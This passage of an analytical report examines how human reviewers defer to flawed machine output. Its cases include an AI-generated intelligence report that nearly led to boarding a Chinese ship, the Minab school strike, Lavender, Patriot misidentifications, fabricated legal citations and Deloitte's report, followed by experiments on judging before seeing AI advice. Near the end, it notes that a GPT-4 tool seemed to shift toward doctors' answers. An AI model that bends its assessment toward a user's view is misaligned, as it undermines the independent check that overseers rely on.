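The two senators insisted that the 1980 alarms had not brought the country close to nuclear war, but GAO officials told Congress in 1985 that US forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". Scott Sagan, a Stanford political scientist cited by the National Security Archive, argued that the same alarms could have been more dangerous during a crisis or a Soviet missile test.

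## Military cases with AI in the chain

The false report about a Chinese ship is the clearest public example of an AI error moving up a military chain of command. Nearly everything publicly known about it comes from a September 2026 CNN story by Lillis and Cohen, which relied on four unnamed people familiar with the episode.

### The Chinese ship report

In the spring of 2026, during the US war with Iran, an analyst at Special Operations Command put intelligence about a ship's cargo manifest into an AI chatbot. The intelligence came from the command's Pacific branch in Hawaii, according to ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026), a long summary of the CNN story. The chatbot combined open-source material with classified signals intelligence and wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then had AI rewrite this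 conclusion in the usual format of an intelligence report, and circulated it.

The military began preparing to intercept the ship. According to CNN, quoted in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026), two sources said that armed personnel were getting ready to board, and one of them and a third person said that military planes were in the air. Just before the operation was due to begin, officials examined the report more closely and found that AI had helped to generate it and that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo. The operation did not go ahead. CNN could not establish what the ship was really carrying.

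| Step | Known | Unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot identifies the cargo | It used the manifest information, open sources and signals intelligence | Why it made the mistake, and whether it was a commercial or a government product |
| Analyst accepts the answer | The analyst circulated it | Whether the analyst opened the sources or had doubts |
| AI formats the report | The result looked like an ordinary intelligence report | Whether the text mentioned AI or included any caveats |
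| Review before circulation | Nothing | Whether anyone reviewed it at all |
| Staff and commanders respond | They prepared to intercept the ship | What evidence they asked for, and whether anyone had given final approval to board |
| Officials take a closer look | They found the error in time | What prompted them, and how they found it |

The row about review before circulation may be the most important. In the CIA process Petersen described, the analyst's own supervisor is best placed to catch a factual mistake. No such person appears in the accounts here, but there may have been one.

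Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, writes that the familiar format apparently made the flawed analysis look like a conventional intelligence product. Commanders have some reason to trust that format, because a person used to have to do some work to fill it in. If 19 in 20 such reports are correct, a commander who receives one can sensibly start to prepare. But the commander will give the same trust to a chatbot's conclusions in that format, even if only 12 in 20 of them are correct.

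The late check worked, but the CNN story does not explain how the error came to light, as Keating (2026) notes in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*. If officials always re-examine the intelligence before a boarding, the chain worked as intended. Sending up aircraft beforehand would then have been a precaution, much like ordering bomber crews to start their engines during the false missile warnings of 1980. If the error was found only because one officer happened to feel uneasy, the next false report might get through.

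Some retellings differ from CNN's report on who caught the error. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* credits the analyst, whereas CNN credits officials who examined the analyst's report. CNN's version is the one to rely on, and it means a later layer of review caught the error.

Keating writes that the incident appears to be a textbook case of automation bias, and the analyst did follow a wrong answer from a machine. But automation bias also requires that other available evidence showed the answer was wrong, and nobody has said whether the analyst could have seen whatever the officials later found. The commanders' mistake, if they made one, was to trust an analyst's report, apparently without knowing that AI was involved.

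It is also unclear whether the AI made the failure more likely. Jacquelyn Schneider, a Stanford researcher and former Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that bad intelligence officers have always failed to tell colleagues how uncertain their data is. She thinks AI makes it much easier to be confident while knowing less about where the data came from. Her explanation is plausible, but nobody has counted how often human errors lead to similar preparations.

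Readers of such reports would struggle to judge them even if they knew that AI had helped. Schuler, citing CNN, reports that different military and intelligence organisations use different systems and safety procedures, and that there is no single standard for verifying what AI produces. According to ynet, a former senior official also said that the government's internal tools are not necessarily very different from commercial ones.

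No official has publicly confirmed the episode. Special Operations Command Pacific and the Pentagon did not respond to CNN. Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, did not immediately comment either, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). The often-repeated claim that the report "almost started a war" is one anonymous person's opinion.

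### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, US missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) reports the local prosecutor's final count of 156 dead, including 120 pupils. An earlier Air Force Times article, citing UN and Iranian officials, reported at least 168 dead.

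The error behind the strike was years old. The school had once stood inside a naval compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Amnesty International's analysis of satellite images, cited by Air Force Times, shows that a wall separating the two appeared between 2013 and 2016. According to preliminary findings that the New York Times reported in March, Central Command relied on target data from the Defense Intelligence Agency, whose database had never been changed to show that the school was now separate from the compound.

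An analyst flagged changes at the site in 2019 using a digital intelligence tool, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times investigation. The tool was not linked to the official target database, so the warning never reached commanders. Staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated the database. The New York Times reported that the imagery was seven years old.

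A reviewer who looked only at the target database could not have found the 2019 warning, however carefully they read, and neither could ten reviewers using the same database. This is an extreme case of correlated errors, and it can happen without any machine advice.

Other evidence was easier to find. The school had its own website and was active on social media, according to a Reuters investigation. In September 2026 a UN fact-finding mission concluded that the school was "clearly identifiable" and that the failure to update the database "went beyond mere negligence". It also found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime. The State Department said it did not consider the report credible.

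US procedure includes optional target vetting, in which staff check the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target. Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but The Decoder reports that it is unclear whether anyone started vetting. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip vetting for strikes on the first day of a campaign. The public evidence does not settle whether staff skipped this layer of review or completed it and still approved the school, which would mean the review failed.

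Staff could have checked the compound long before the war, because it was a fixed site that the military had listed for years. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, but haste would be a stronger explanation if someone had added the compound at the last minute, which nobody has shown. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once led Project Maven, the programme behind the Pentagon's main targeting system, told the Los Angeles Times that there was no excuse for a command failing to verify its intelligence. He also said targeting had withered as a career field over two decades while the military concentrated on counterterrorism.

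### The disputed part played by Maven

Palantir's Maven Smart System combines satellite images, drone video, radar data and signals intelligence. Air Force Times reports that Maven classifies targets, recommends weapons, and uses Anthropic's Claude to rank targets by importance and draft a legal justification for each strike. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), an opinion piece that cites Reuters, reports 13,500 US strikes in Iran, almost all of them supported by Maven.

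It is therefore likely that Maven had some part in the Minab strike. Its exact part is in dispute:

- Former military officials told the news outlet Semafor in March that "Humans — not AI — are to blame", because people had supplied Maven with outdated data.
- The Decoder cites earlier reports that Maven, with Claude, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. It does not establish that the school was one of them.
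- Bloomberg reported in October that the Pentagon's unpublished investigation blames flawed intelligence, out-of-date imagery and an overreliance on AI, according to Crust News.

These accounts may all be true. "Overreliance on AI" could mean that staff accepted a target the system proposed without checking it properly, or that they expected the software to flag outdated entries and it didn't. Both would be forms of deference. But the phrase could also mean that AI let commanders plan more strikes than their staff had time to vet, in which case the cause was workload.

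The same mistake could have happened without AI, because the false entry was in the database. Some US target data in Syria was 10 or 20 years old in the mid-2010s, according to The Decoder. The database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual data entry. In 2020, Congress's audit office warned of long-standing deficiencies. The database's automated replacement is years behind schedule.

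Accuracy figures for Maven don't resolve the dispute either. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, published by Bloomberg in 2024, in which the system identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. The figures are old, and they measure how well the system recognises objects in images, whereas the known problem at Minab was a wrong label on a building the military had already located.

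To show that AI weakened the review, investigators would need evidence of what the reviewers did, such as records that they spent less time on targets from Maven than on others, or that they had a recent picture of the school and still followed the system's recommendation. Nobody has published such evidence, so Minab is not a proven case of deference to AI.

### Official findings and changes after the strike

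The Pentagon opened an independent investigation into the Iran school strike in March 2026 and interviewed service members involved, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. A separate intelligence review would normally follow such a strike, but CNN reported in July that nobody had ordered one and quoted an official who said, "There was no detailed analysis conducted". That month, lawmakers demanded that the Pentagon release the investigation's findings, according to Stewart and Ali (2026), *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*.

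The investigators had nearly finished their report months before October, according to Bloomberg. Advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had told staff that it would not come out until after the midterm elections on 3 November at the earliest. The Pentagon does not appear to have released it by early December. The finding about overreliance on AI is therefore known only from a short second-hand description, without the evidence or reasoning behind it.

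The targeting process changed sooner. Keating, citing Bloomberg, reports that Palantir upgraded Maven to re-review the underlying intelligence before making a recommendation. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* reports that Central Command also tightened its targeting procedures and used AI more to verify intelligence.

Whether this would have saved the school depends on what the AI checks. If it only rereads the same database, it will find the same wrong entry, but it might find the mistake if it can also search the tool that held the 2019 warning or compare the target with recent images. Some targeting experts suggested automatically comparing targets with public services such as Google Maps, which would add separate evidence and flag any mismatch for a person to examine.

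The person reviewing flagged targets needs enough time to examine each one. Air Force Times, citing Politico, reported in March that Hegseth had cut the staff of the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence by about 90 per cent, and Central Command's civilian casualty assessment team from ten people to one. It is unclear whether any of the staff who were cut would have examined the Minab target. If new automatic checks flagged 5 per cent of 1,000 targets in a day, one person working for 12 hours would have about 14 minutes for each of the 50 alerts, and three people sharing the work would have about 43 minutes for each.

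Witnesses at a congressional hearing in September warned that human approval may not ensure control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). By November, Palantir had made civilian protection part of its sales pitch (Time, 2026, *Palantir's New Pitch*). Neither Palantir nor the military seems to have published figures on how many errors the new checks catch.

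### Lavender

Reports about Lavender, an Israeli targeting system, include a much more direct claim that people deferred to a machine. In April 2024 the Israeli outlet +972 Magazine published an investigation by the journalist Yuval Abraham, based on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. The officers said Lavender used surveillance data to estimate how likely people in Gaza were to belong to an armed group, and that early in the war it had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants.

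One officer described checking each target for about 20 seconds before approving it. The check was mainly to confirm that the person was a man, because the armed groups had no women in the relevant roles. According to the investigation, the army did not require officers to examine the raw intelligence behind the machine's choice. In Keating's summary, Israeli personnel often served as a "rubber stamp", despite evidence that the system was wrong as much as 10 per cent of the time.

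The officers said that the error rate came from a manual check of several hundred names, after which the army approved wide use of the list. If that is right, their superiors had accepted a known error rate and a very short review, and officers were not approving names because they thought the system was infallible. Weak scrutiny would then have been a policy, whereas automation bias usually means a mistake by the reviewer.

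If the 10 per cent rate applied to the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people were on it by mistake. A check that the target is a man can catch such a mistake only when the person is a woman. It would miss a man listed because he shares a militant's name or now has the militant's old telephone. Even a more general check would catch few mistakes in 20 seconds. In Lijo's model of checking, if an error takes five minutes to find on average, a reviewer has about a 6 per cent chance of finding it in 20 seconds.

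The number of names helps explain the short checks. Spending 20 seconds on each of 37,000 people takes about 206 hours, while spending 10 minutes on each takes more than 6,000. The officers said the army had previously used a longer process to approve individuals as targets, but only for a much smaller number of senior militants. The army began using the machine at the same time as the number of targets rose, so a comparison with earlier practice cannot separate the two effects. A list of 37,000 names compiled by people might have received equally hurried checks.

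The Israeli military rejected this account. It denied using an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. It described the tool as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people approved for attack. It also said analysts must examine each target independently to verify that it meets the requirements of international law and the military's own rules.

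The dispute is partly about what to call the system and partly about what officers do in practice. Both sides could be right about practice, since a rule may require an independent examination while officers under pressure spend 20 seconds on it. The officers may also have described only one unit or a few weeks, and the investigation does not show how common their experience was. Records of when each officer opened and approved a file would do much to settle the matter, but the military has not published them.

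### The Patriot incidents of 2003

People deferred to automated classifications in war long before modern AI. The Patriot is an American air defence system that tracks objects by radar and uses fixed rules to classify them. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen.

The first was a British Tornado returning to Kuwait on 23 March. A 2004 report by a Ministry of Defence board of inquiry found that the Patriot had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The battery also received no valid reply from the electronic system that identifies friendly aircraft. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, believed a missile was coming towards them, and fired.

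The crew relied on the classification, but they had little evidence against it. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could talk to battalion headquarters only through a neighbouring battery. They lacked the wider picture of air traffic that might have shown a returning aircraft, and headquarters had little chance to correct them. The board also found that their training had focused more on recognising general types of threat than on spotting false alarms.

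On 2 April another battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18. Scharre describes the incident in *Army of None* (2018), a book on autonomous weapons. The system had misidentified the aircraft as a ballistic missile, and a higher level of command, acting on the same false track, ordered the battery to make its launchers ready. Nobody ordered the battery to fire, but it was in automatic mode and fired once the launchers were ready.

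Contact with higher command did not help in the second incident because the people there were looking at the same machine error. Officers also shared a machine error during the false missile warning of November 1979, but they could check the sensors directly. The Patriot staff had far less information to check the track against, and only moments to do it.

The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, published a summary of its own review in 2005. It found that the Patriot's procedures were largely automatic and that the army had trained operators to trust the software, an approach suited to heavy missile attacks. In the war, however, Patriots engaged only nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties.

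With so many friendly aircraft, a very accurate system can still raise many false alarms. Suppose every flight passed within range of a Patriot and the system mistook only one in 4,500 for a missile. It would have produced about nine false alarms, as many as there were real missiles. An operator who knew only that the system was right about friendly aircraft 99.98 per cent of the time would not have known that half of its warnings were false.

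### Time, evidence and knowledge of the machine

| Case | Time to check | Access to the underlying evidence | Did people know a machine was involved? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese ship | Unknown, but enough for a late check | Officials examined it shortly before the operation; earlier access unclear | The analyst did; others apparently learned late |
| Minab school | Potentially years, since the site was fixed | The 2019 warning was outside the target database; the school's website was public | Maven was in wide use, but its role in this target is disputed |
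| Lavender | About 20 seconds, according to one officer | Not required, according to the officers; the military says analysts examine each target | Yes |
| Patriot, Tornado | About a minute | The battery's own radar, without the wider air picture | Yes |
| Patriot, F/A-18 | Very short | Higher command acted on the same false track | Yes |

Knowing that a machine was involved did not protect the two Patriot crews. If the account of Lavender is accurate, it did not protect the people whom officers approved as targets either. A label on the ship report might have prompted an earlier check, but these cases give little reason to expect that.

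More time would probably have helped the Patriot crews, who could have asked someone else to identify the aircraft. At Minab, years were not enough, because nobody connected the warning to the database. Only in the ship case did someone stop the error, by going back to the intelligence behind the report. The missile warning officers succeeded in a similar way, whereas reviewers of the 2002 Iraq estimate mostly saw conclusions.

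Five incidents cannot establish a general rule, especially since people know about them only because something went badly wrong or nearly did, as with the older intelligence failures. None of them has a matching all-human chain for comparison.

Anonymous sources and secrecy limit all of this evidence. Readers cannot identify the sources for the ship and Lavender accounts or judge what access they had. The Pentagon has not released its Minab report, so public knowledge of it depends on leaks and press investigations. Official inquiries examined the Patriot case, but the Defense Science Board released only a summary. None of the public accounts includes the records needed to measure scrutiny directly, such as how long each reviewer spent on a target and which sources they opened.

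## Cases from forensics, courts and companies

Much of what the public knows about AI errors in the military comes from leaks. Judges and inspectors general can require people to explain what they read and assumed, so some civilian errors are easier to trace from one level of review to the next.

### Brandon Mayfield's fingerprint

In March 2004, terrorists bombed commuter trains in Madrid, killing about 200 people. Spanish police found fingerprints on a bag of detonators and sent images of them to the FBI through Interpol. In May the FBI arrested Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon, because its laboratory had matched one of the prints to him. The print came from an Algerian man, Ouhnane Daoud. The most detailed account of the mistake is the U.S. Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Handling of the Brandon Mayfield Case* (2006).

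The Mayfield case predates modern AI, but it began with suggestions from a computer. An FBI examiner marked features of the fingerprint, such as the points where ridges end or split, and the computer compared them with prints in databases covering more than 47 million people. It returned lists of up to 20 similar prints. Mayfield's, on file from a teenage arrest, was fourth on one list.

| Who | What they had | What they did |
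|---|---|---|
| First examiner | The Madrid print, the computer's lists and Mayfield's prints | Declared a match and stopped comparing the other candidates on that list |
| Verifier | The same prints, and the first examiner's conclusion | Confirmed the match |
| Unit chief | The same prints, and both conclusions | Agreed, before making a full examination of his own |
| Two other examiners, informally | The same prints, for a short time | Noticed differences but did not complete a comparison |
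| Another unit chief | The written report | Checked its format and required contents |
| Spanish police | The bag, the print and Mayfield's prints | Reported a negative result, and later identified Daoud |
| Court-appointed expert | The FBI's identification to review | Agreed with the FBI |

The FBI examiners could all look at the evidence themselves. They had a photograph of the print rather than the bag, but the inspector general concluded that this did not cause the error. Mayfield's and Daoud's prints were unusually alike, and ten of the points that examiners used to match the print from the bag to Mayfield also matched Daoud's finger.

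After finding those similarities, the examiners began to see further details in the blurred print that were only in Mayfield's print. The upper left part of the blurred print did not match Mayfield's at all. The first examiner attributed this to a separate touch, although the ridges ran consistently across the gap. The unit chief said this area gave him "heartburn from the get-go", but he accepted the explanation.

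The inspector general found that the examiners had not trusted the computer too much, since the first examiner had used it to search for at least seven other prints from Madrid without declaring a match. The computer still contributed to the mistake because it finds the most similar prints on file. If the right person is not in the database, as in this case, it returns the wrong people whose prints are hardest to rule out.

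Suppose one finger in 100 million looks as much like the Madrid print as Mayfield's did. Detectives who compared the print with all ten fingers of ten suspects would have about a one-in-a-million chance of finding such a lookalike. A search of 470 million fingers would turn up about five on average. Nobody knows the real rate, but the example shows how a machine can make later review harder even if no one defers to it, by picking out a candidate that is likely to fool every reviewer in the same way.

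It is less clear whether the examiners also deferred to one another. Like the second inspectors in Cymek's non-blinded experiment, the verifier knew what a colleague had concluded, and some members of an expert panel thought this knowledge had "tainted" the verification. The unit chief who chose the verifier had already told the first examiner that the comparison looked good.

The inspector general found no compelling evidence of this, partly because the court's expert, who had no FBI colleagues to protect, made the same mistake. But the court had appointed the expert to review the FBI's identification, so the expert presumably knew the FBI's answer too. The expert's agreement makes loyalty a less likely explanation, but knowing the FBI's answer could still have affected what each person saw. The verifier declined to be interviewed, and the FBI had not required him to record his reasons.

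The laboratory had a chance to correct itself on 13 April, when the FBI learned of the negative result in Spain. Two days later, before learning why the result was negative, the examiners repeated that they were "absolutely confident". By then they knew that Mayfield was a Muslim who had represented a convicted terrorist. One examiner admitted that the laboratory might have been more sceptical of the match if it had pointed to someone without that background.

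The judge also received a weaker account of the doubts. In the sworn statement supporting Mayfield's arrest, an FBI agent described a "100% identification" and did not mention the mismatched area. The agent called the Spanish findings preliminary and wrote that the Spanish police seemed satisfied after meeting the FBI. An earlier draft had stated the negative result directly, but the FBI's representative in Madrid objected because Spanish sources had shared it in confidence. People can therefore leave doubts out of an assessment because of secrecy as well as deference.

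On 19 May, after Mayfield had spent two weeks in jail, the court's expert agreed with the FBI that the print was his. The same day, Spanish police told the FBI that it was Daoud's.

### An outline shared between law firms

In *Lacey v. State Farm*, an insurance lawsuit, two law firms represented the same client. In April 2025, a partner at Ellis George used three AI tools to outline a ten-page brief. He sent the outline to the other firm, K&L Gates, without mentioning AI. The finished brief went to Michael Wilner, a retired judge whom the court had appointed as special master to handle disputes over evidence.

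About nine of the brief's 27 citations were wrong in some way, and at least two of the cited cases did not exist. Wilner's sanctions order and sworn statements from three of the lawyers, filed in the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California in 2025, describe how each person handled the citations.

| Who | What they saw | What they did about the citations |
|---|---|---|
| Ellis George partner | Results from the AI tools | Put them in the outline, believing that they were accurate |
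| K&L Gates associate | The outline | Checked the cases he had found himself, but believed that the outline's had already had a check |
| K&L Gates partner | The outline and a draft | Gave general comments and presumed that a citation check would follow |
| Ellis George partner, before filing | The revised brief | Assumed that someone had done the check |
| Special master | The filed brief | Looked up several cases and could not find one of them, or a quotation from another |

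Any of the lawyers could have looked up the cases in a legal database, but each expected someone else to do it, much as each office that handled Curveball's reports expected another to check him. The K&L Gates lawyers didn't know that AI was involved, so they were relying on a colleague they respected rather than on a machine. Their firm blocked lawyers without special training from using such AI tools, but AI-generated research still reached them by email.

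Wilner told the lawyers about the two problems he had found. About two hours later they filed a new version that fixed both but still contained about six other AI errors. The K&L Gates partner said he had been confident that the problem was limited to what Wilner had found, and had attributed it mostly to formatting and filing difficulties. The lawyers checked every citation only after Wilner ordered them to explain what had happened.

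A small random check would probably have revealed that the brief was unreliable. Nine of its 27 citations were faulty, so a reader who checked five at random would have had an 89 per cent chance of finding at least one fault. But some of the faults were minor, such as a wrong page number, and the reader would have had only a 34 per cent chance of finding at least one of the two non-existent cases. A reviewer who finds a fault in a sample therefore needs to check the rest.

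Wilner wrote that the false cases had persuaded or at least intrigued him, and had almost ended up in a judicial order. He threw out the briefs and ordered the two firms to pay $31,100.

### Two withdrawn court rulings

Elsewhere, false material did get into judges' rulings. On 30 June 2025, Judge Julien Neals in New Jersey refused to dismiss a shareholder lawsuit against CorMedix. The defendants' lawyers said that his opinion contained false quotations and misstated the outcomes of earlier cases, according to a letter to Neals from the chair of the Senate Judiciary Committee (Grassley, 2025).

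On 20 July, Judge Henry Wingate in Mississippi temporarily blocked a state law against diversity programmes in schools. His order misquoted the law and referred to four people who do not appear in the case, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Scrutinizes Federal Judges’ Apparent AI Use in Drafting Error-Ridden Rulings*.

Both judges later acknowledged that their staff had used AI. Neals (2025) wrote that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for research, without telling anyone and against the rules of his chambers. Wingate (2025) wrote that a law clerk had used the AI tool Perplexity as a "drafting assistant" to compile public information from the case. Both judges said drafts normally go through several levels of review, but in each case an early draft had gone out by mistake.

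If so, no later review took place that could have been weakened. But neither judge explained who had released the draft or whether he had read it himself. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Calls on the Federal Judiciary to Formally Regulate AI Use* describes the orders as ones "that the judges approved". A judge who read and approved a false draft would be a much better example of deference than one whose office posted the wrong file.

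The judges and their clerks could have checked the quotations against the case files and legal databases, but the losing side's lawyers caught the errors in both cases. CorMedix's lawyer wrote to Neals 22 days after the opinion, without asking him to reconsider the ruling, according to the ABA Journal's *Federal judge withdraws opinion after lawyer points out fake quotes*. Neals withdrew the opinion the next day. In Mississippi, the state attorney general's office objected, and Wingate, who initially called the mistakes "clerical", replaced his order within three days of issuing it.

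Neals reached the same decision in a new opinion in August. That does not prove the errors were harmless, because he had already committed himself to an answer.

Judge Wingate now requires a second law clerk to review every draft independently, and staff must attach printed copies of the cited cases. This makes it easier for him to check the evidence.

### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

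The consulting firm Deloitte spent about six months reviewing an IT system that automates penalties for Australian welfare recipients. The government department that commissioned the A$440,000 report published it in July 2025. The report contained three nonexistent academic references and an invented quotation from a court judgment, according to an Australian Financial Review article reproduced in RealKM's *Deloitte AI report* (2025).

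Deloitte's own reviewers had the first chance to catch these errors. In an apology letter to the department, Deloitte (2025) accepted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". That could mean nobody reviewed the report, or that reviewers read it without opening the references.

Officials at the department could also have looked up the references. They accepted the report and began to act on its urgent findings, according to the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review Final Report* (2025). They had hired Deloitte for an independent review, so they may have thought checking its footnotes was Deloitte's job.

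Christopher Rudge, a welfare researcher at the University of Sydney, recognised the errors. Accounting Times reports that he found more than a dozen fabricated points attributed to his colleagues. A journalist then asked the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations about works including a supposed book by the academic Lisa Burton Crawford, according to emails the department released. As in the Lacey case, the first errors were a sign of others, and on 27 August the department also asked Deloitte about court cases cited in the report.

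The department replaced the report in September and described the changes as "a small number of corrections to references and footnotes". The newspaper counted more than a dozen deletions. The Australian Greens' *Greens slam Deloitte’s unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle* reports that Deloitte refunded A$97,587, less than a quarter of the fee.

Deloitte admitted using AI but did not say that AI had caused the errors, according to the news report *Deloitte to Compensate Albanese Government After Employing AI in $440,000 Report*. The department said the recommendations had not changed. An invented book may have no bearing on a finding about computer code, but a reader who discovers one has reason to wonder whether anyone checked the rest of the report.

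### Who caught the errors

In all of these cases, someone outside the organisation caught its error. Most of these people also had separate knowledge or a strong reason to look. The Spanish police had another man's fingerprint, CorMedix's lawyer knew what the company had said, and Rudge knew his colleagues' work. Wilner had no special knowledge, but he had to decide the dispute and wanted to read the cases.

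The failures inside the organisations were less alike. At the FBI, trained examiners studied the evidence and still reached the wrong conclusion. Another fingerprint examiner might well have agreed with them, as the court's expert did. In the Lacey case, nobody opened the citations in the outline, so an additional careful reader would probably have prevented the false brief.

These outsiders also had time to object. The CorMedix opinion stood for more than three weeks, and the Deloitte report had been public for weeks before the press questioned it. They could also see the documents, whereas outsiders rarely see an intelligence report or a target nomination before anyone acts on it.

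### Haste and AI

Ordinary haste could explain some of these failures without any special effect of AI.

- **Mayfield:** The first examiner worked over a weekend on an urgent terrorism case. But the inspector general found no evidence that pressure caused the error, and the verifier waited for Mayfield's original inked prints before deciding. The laboratory then had weeks to reconsider. Lack of time may have mattered more for the two informal examiners, who both said they had too little of it to study the prints fully.
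- **Lacey:** The Ellis George partner was preparing for another trial and blamed "haste to meet the filing deadline". Yet he sent the outline five days before the brief was due, and the lawyers exchanged drafts for three of those days. A misunderstanding about who would check the citations explains more than the deadline does.
- **The court rulings:** Wingate's order was a temporary restraining order, which courts often issue quickly, and he described his workload as very heavy. The CorMedix lawsuit dated from 2021, so there was less obvious urgency.
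- **Deloitte:** The review lasted about six months. The final draft may still have been rushed, but the length of the project makes haste a weaker explanation.

Haste also doesn't explain invented cases very well. A hurried lawyer may give the wrong page number or misread a case, but is unlikely to make one up by accident. AI tools can produce a false citation that looks complete and supports the argument. As with the report format in the Chinese ship case, colleagues may trust it because producing a complete citation used to take a person some work.

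AI and haste may reinforce each other, since people short of time have more reason to use AI and less time to check it. To separate the two effects, researchers could plant errors in drafts, label the drafts as AI or human work, and give half the reviewers a tight deadline. If reviewers caught fewer errors under the deadline but the label made no difference, haste would be enough to explain the decline.

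### Why caught errors are a poor sample

As with the older intelligence failures, the public record leaves out errors that a colleague corrected in time, as well as errors that nobody has noticed.

The number of public failures is therefore a poor measure of how good internal review is. Suppose two organisations each make 1,000 errors. Reviewers at the first catch 900, and outsiders notice 20 of the remaining 100. Reviewers at the second catch 600, and outsiders notice 20 of the remaining 400. Both have 20 public failures, but the second has released four times as many errors.

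Public cases also over-represent errors that are easy to prove. Anyone can search for a book or court case and find that it does not exist, but showing that a report misread a real source takes more work and expertise. If outsiders catch 60 of 100 invented sources but only 5 of 100 misread ones, 92 per cent of the errors they catch will be inventions, even though the two kinds are equally common. This may also make AI's share of the problem look too large, because invented sources suggest AI use more strongly than misreadings do.

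The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2025) told the Senate that it does not systematically track cases in which judges take action over suspected AI use in court filings. The office also keeps no statistics on judges who withdraw opinions, according to The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a legal blog.

After the Mayfield case, the FBI laboratory looked for other mistakes. It reviewed earlier computer-assisted identifications from digital images and began monthly checks for prisoners facing execution whose convictions or sentences might have depended on an FBI fingerprint match.

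## Tests of review designs that protect independent judgement

Organisations often add extra checks after an error, as Judge Wingate did with his second law clerk. Researchers have tested some of these checks, usually one at a time and on people who work alone with an AI, so the evidence is better for the first person in a chain of command than for later reviewers.

### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

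Independent judgement is easiest to protect where the first user consults the AI. That user can record their own answer before seeing the AI's, then decide whether to change it.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three ways of delaying an AI's advice. They recruited 199 people online, who looked at pictures of meals and picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI gave correct suggestions for three-quarters of the meals. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to answer first, click a button to see the suggestion, or wait 30 seconds for it.

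When the AI was wrong, people in these three delayed designs picked the right ingredient 27 per cent of the time, compared with 8 per cent for those who saw the suggestion immediately. People with no AI were right 49 per cent of the time, so delay recovered a little under half of the lost accuracy. The three kinds of delay did not differ significantly, so answering first may be no better than a short wait.

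People may also change an early answer once they see the AI's. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, asked 150 people to read witness statements and rate each defendant's probability of guilt as high, medium or low. A fictitious AI got the last of three cases wrong. On that case, 66 per cent of those who gave their judgement before seeing the AI's rating were right, compared with 37 per cent of those who saw the rating first.

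The people who had judged first then saw the wrong rating and had to confirm or change their answer. Only 43 per cent gave the right answer after seeing it, not significantly more than the 34 per cent in the other group. In a second experiment, with 260 people, about 30 per cent of each group were right in all three cases that the AI got wrong.

Only 10 of the 74 people who judged first in the original experiment adopted the AI's answer. The number who were right fell from 49 before they saw the AI's rating to 32 afterwards. The remaining 32 must have chosen "medium", the only other option. A supervisor who saw only the final answers would therefore receive a hedge from many people who had first been right. The chain of command needs to keep the first answer and pass it on with the revised one.

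Other trials found less harm. In a radiography study, *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, participants gave a diagnosis before seeing the AI's. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong. At those rates, seeing the AI's diagnosis improves average accuracy if the AI is right in more than about 26 per cent of cases. Students' accuracy fell by 9.6 points when the AI was wrong, so the threshold for them is about 42 per cent.

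Experienced professionals who record their own answers first may hardly change them after seeing an AI's. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) gave X-rays to 19 veterinary radiologists. Those who saw the AI's findings from the start agreed with 71 per cent of the problems it flagged, compared with 65 per cent for those who recorded their own findings first. The second group revised only 70 of 10,560 findings after seeing the AI's. The two groups were almost equally accurate and took about the same time, but the study had too few radiologists to rule out a moderate difference in either.

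*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 70 doctors and a customised version of GPT-4. On difficult cases, doctors who answered before seeing the AI's opinion scored 75 per cent at first and 82 per cent after seeing it. Doctors who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85 per cent, and the difference between 82 and 85 per cent could be due to chance. Among doctors who followed the instructions, answering first added about a minute and a half to a case of ten to twelve minutes.

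The researchers also noticed that the AI seemed to move towards the doctor's answer when the doctor had gone first, even though it was supposed to assess each case independently. An organisation that wants two independent opinions has to hide each reviewer's opinion from the other.

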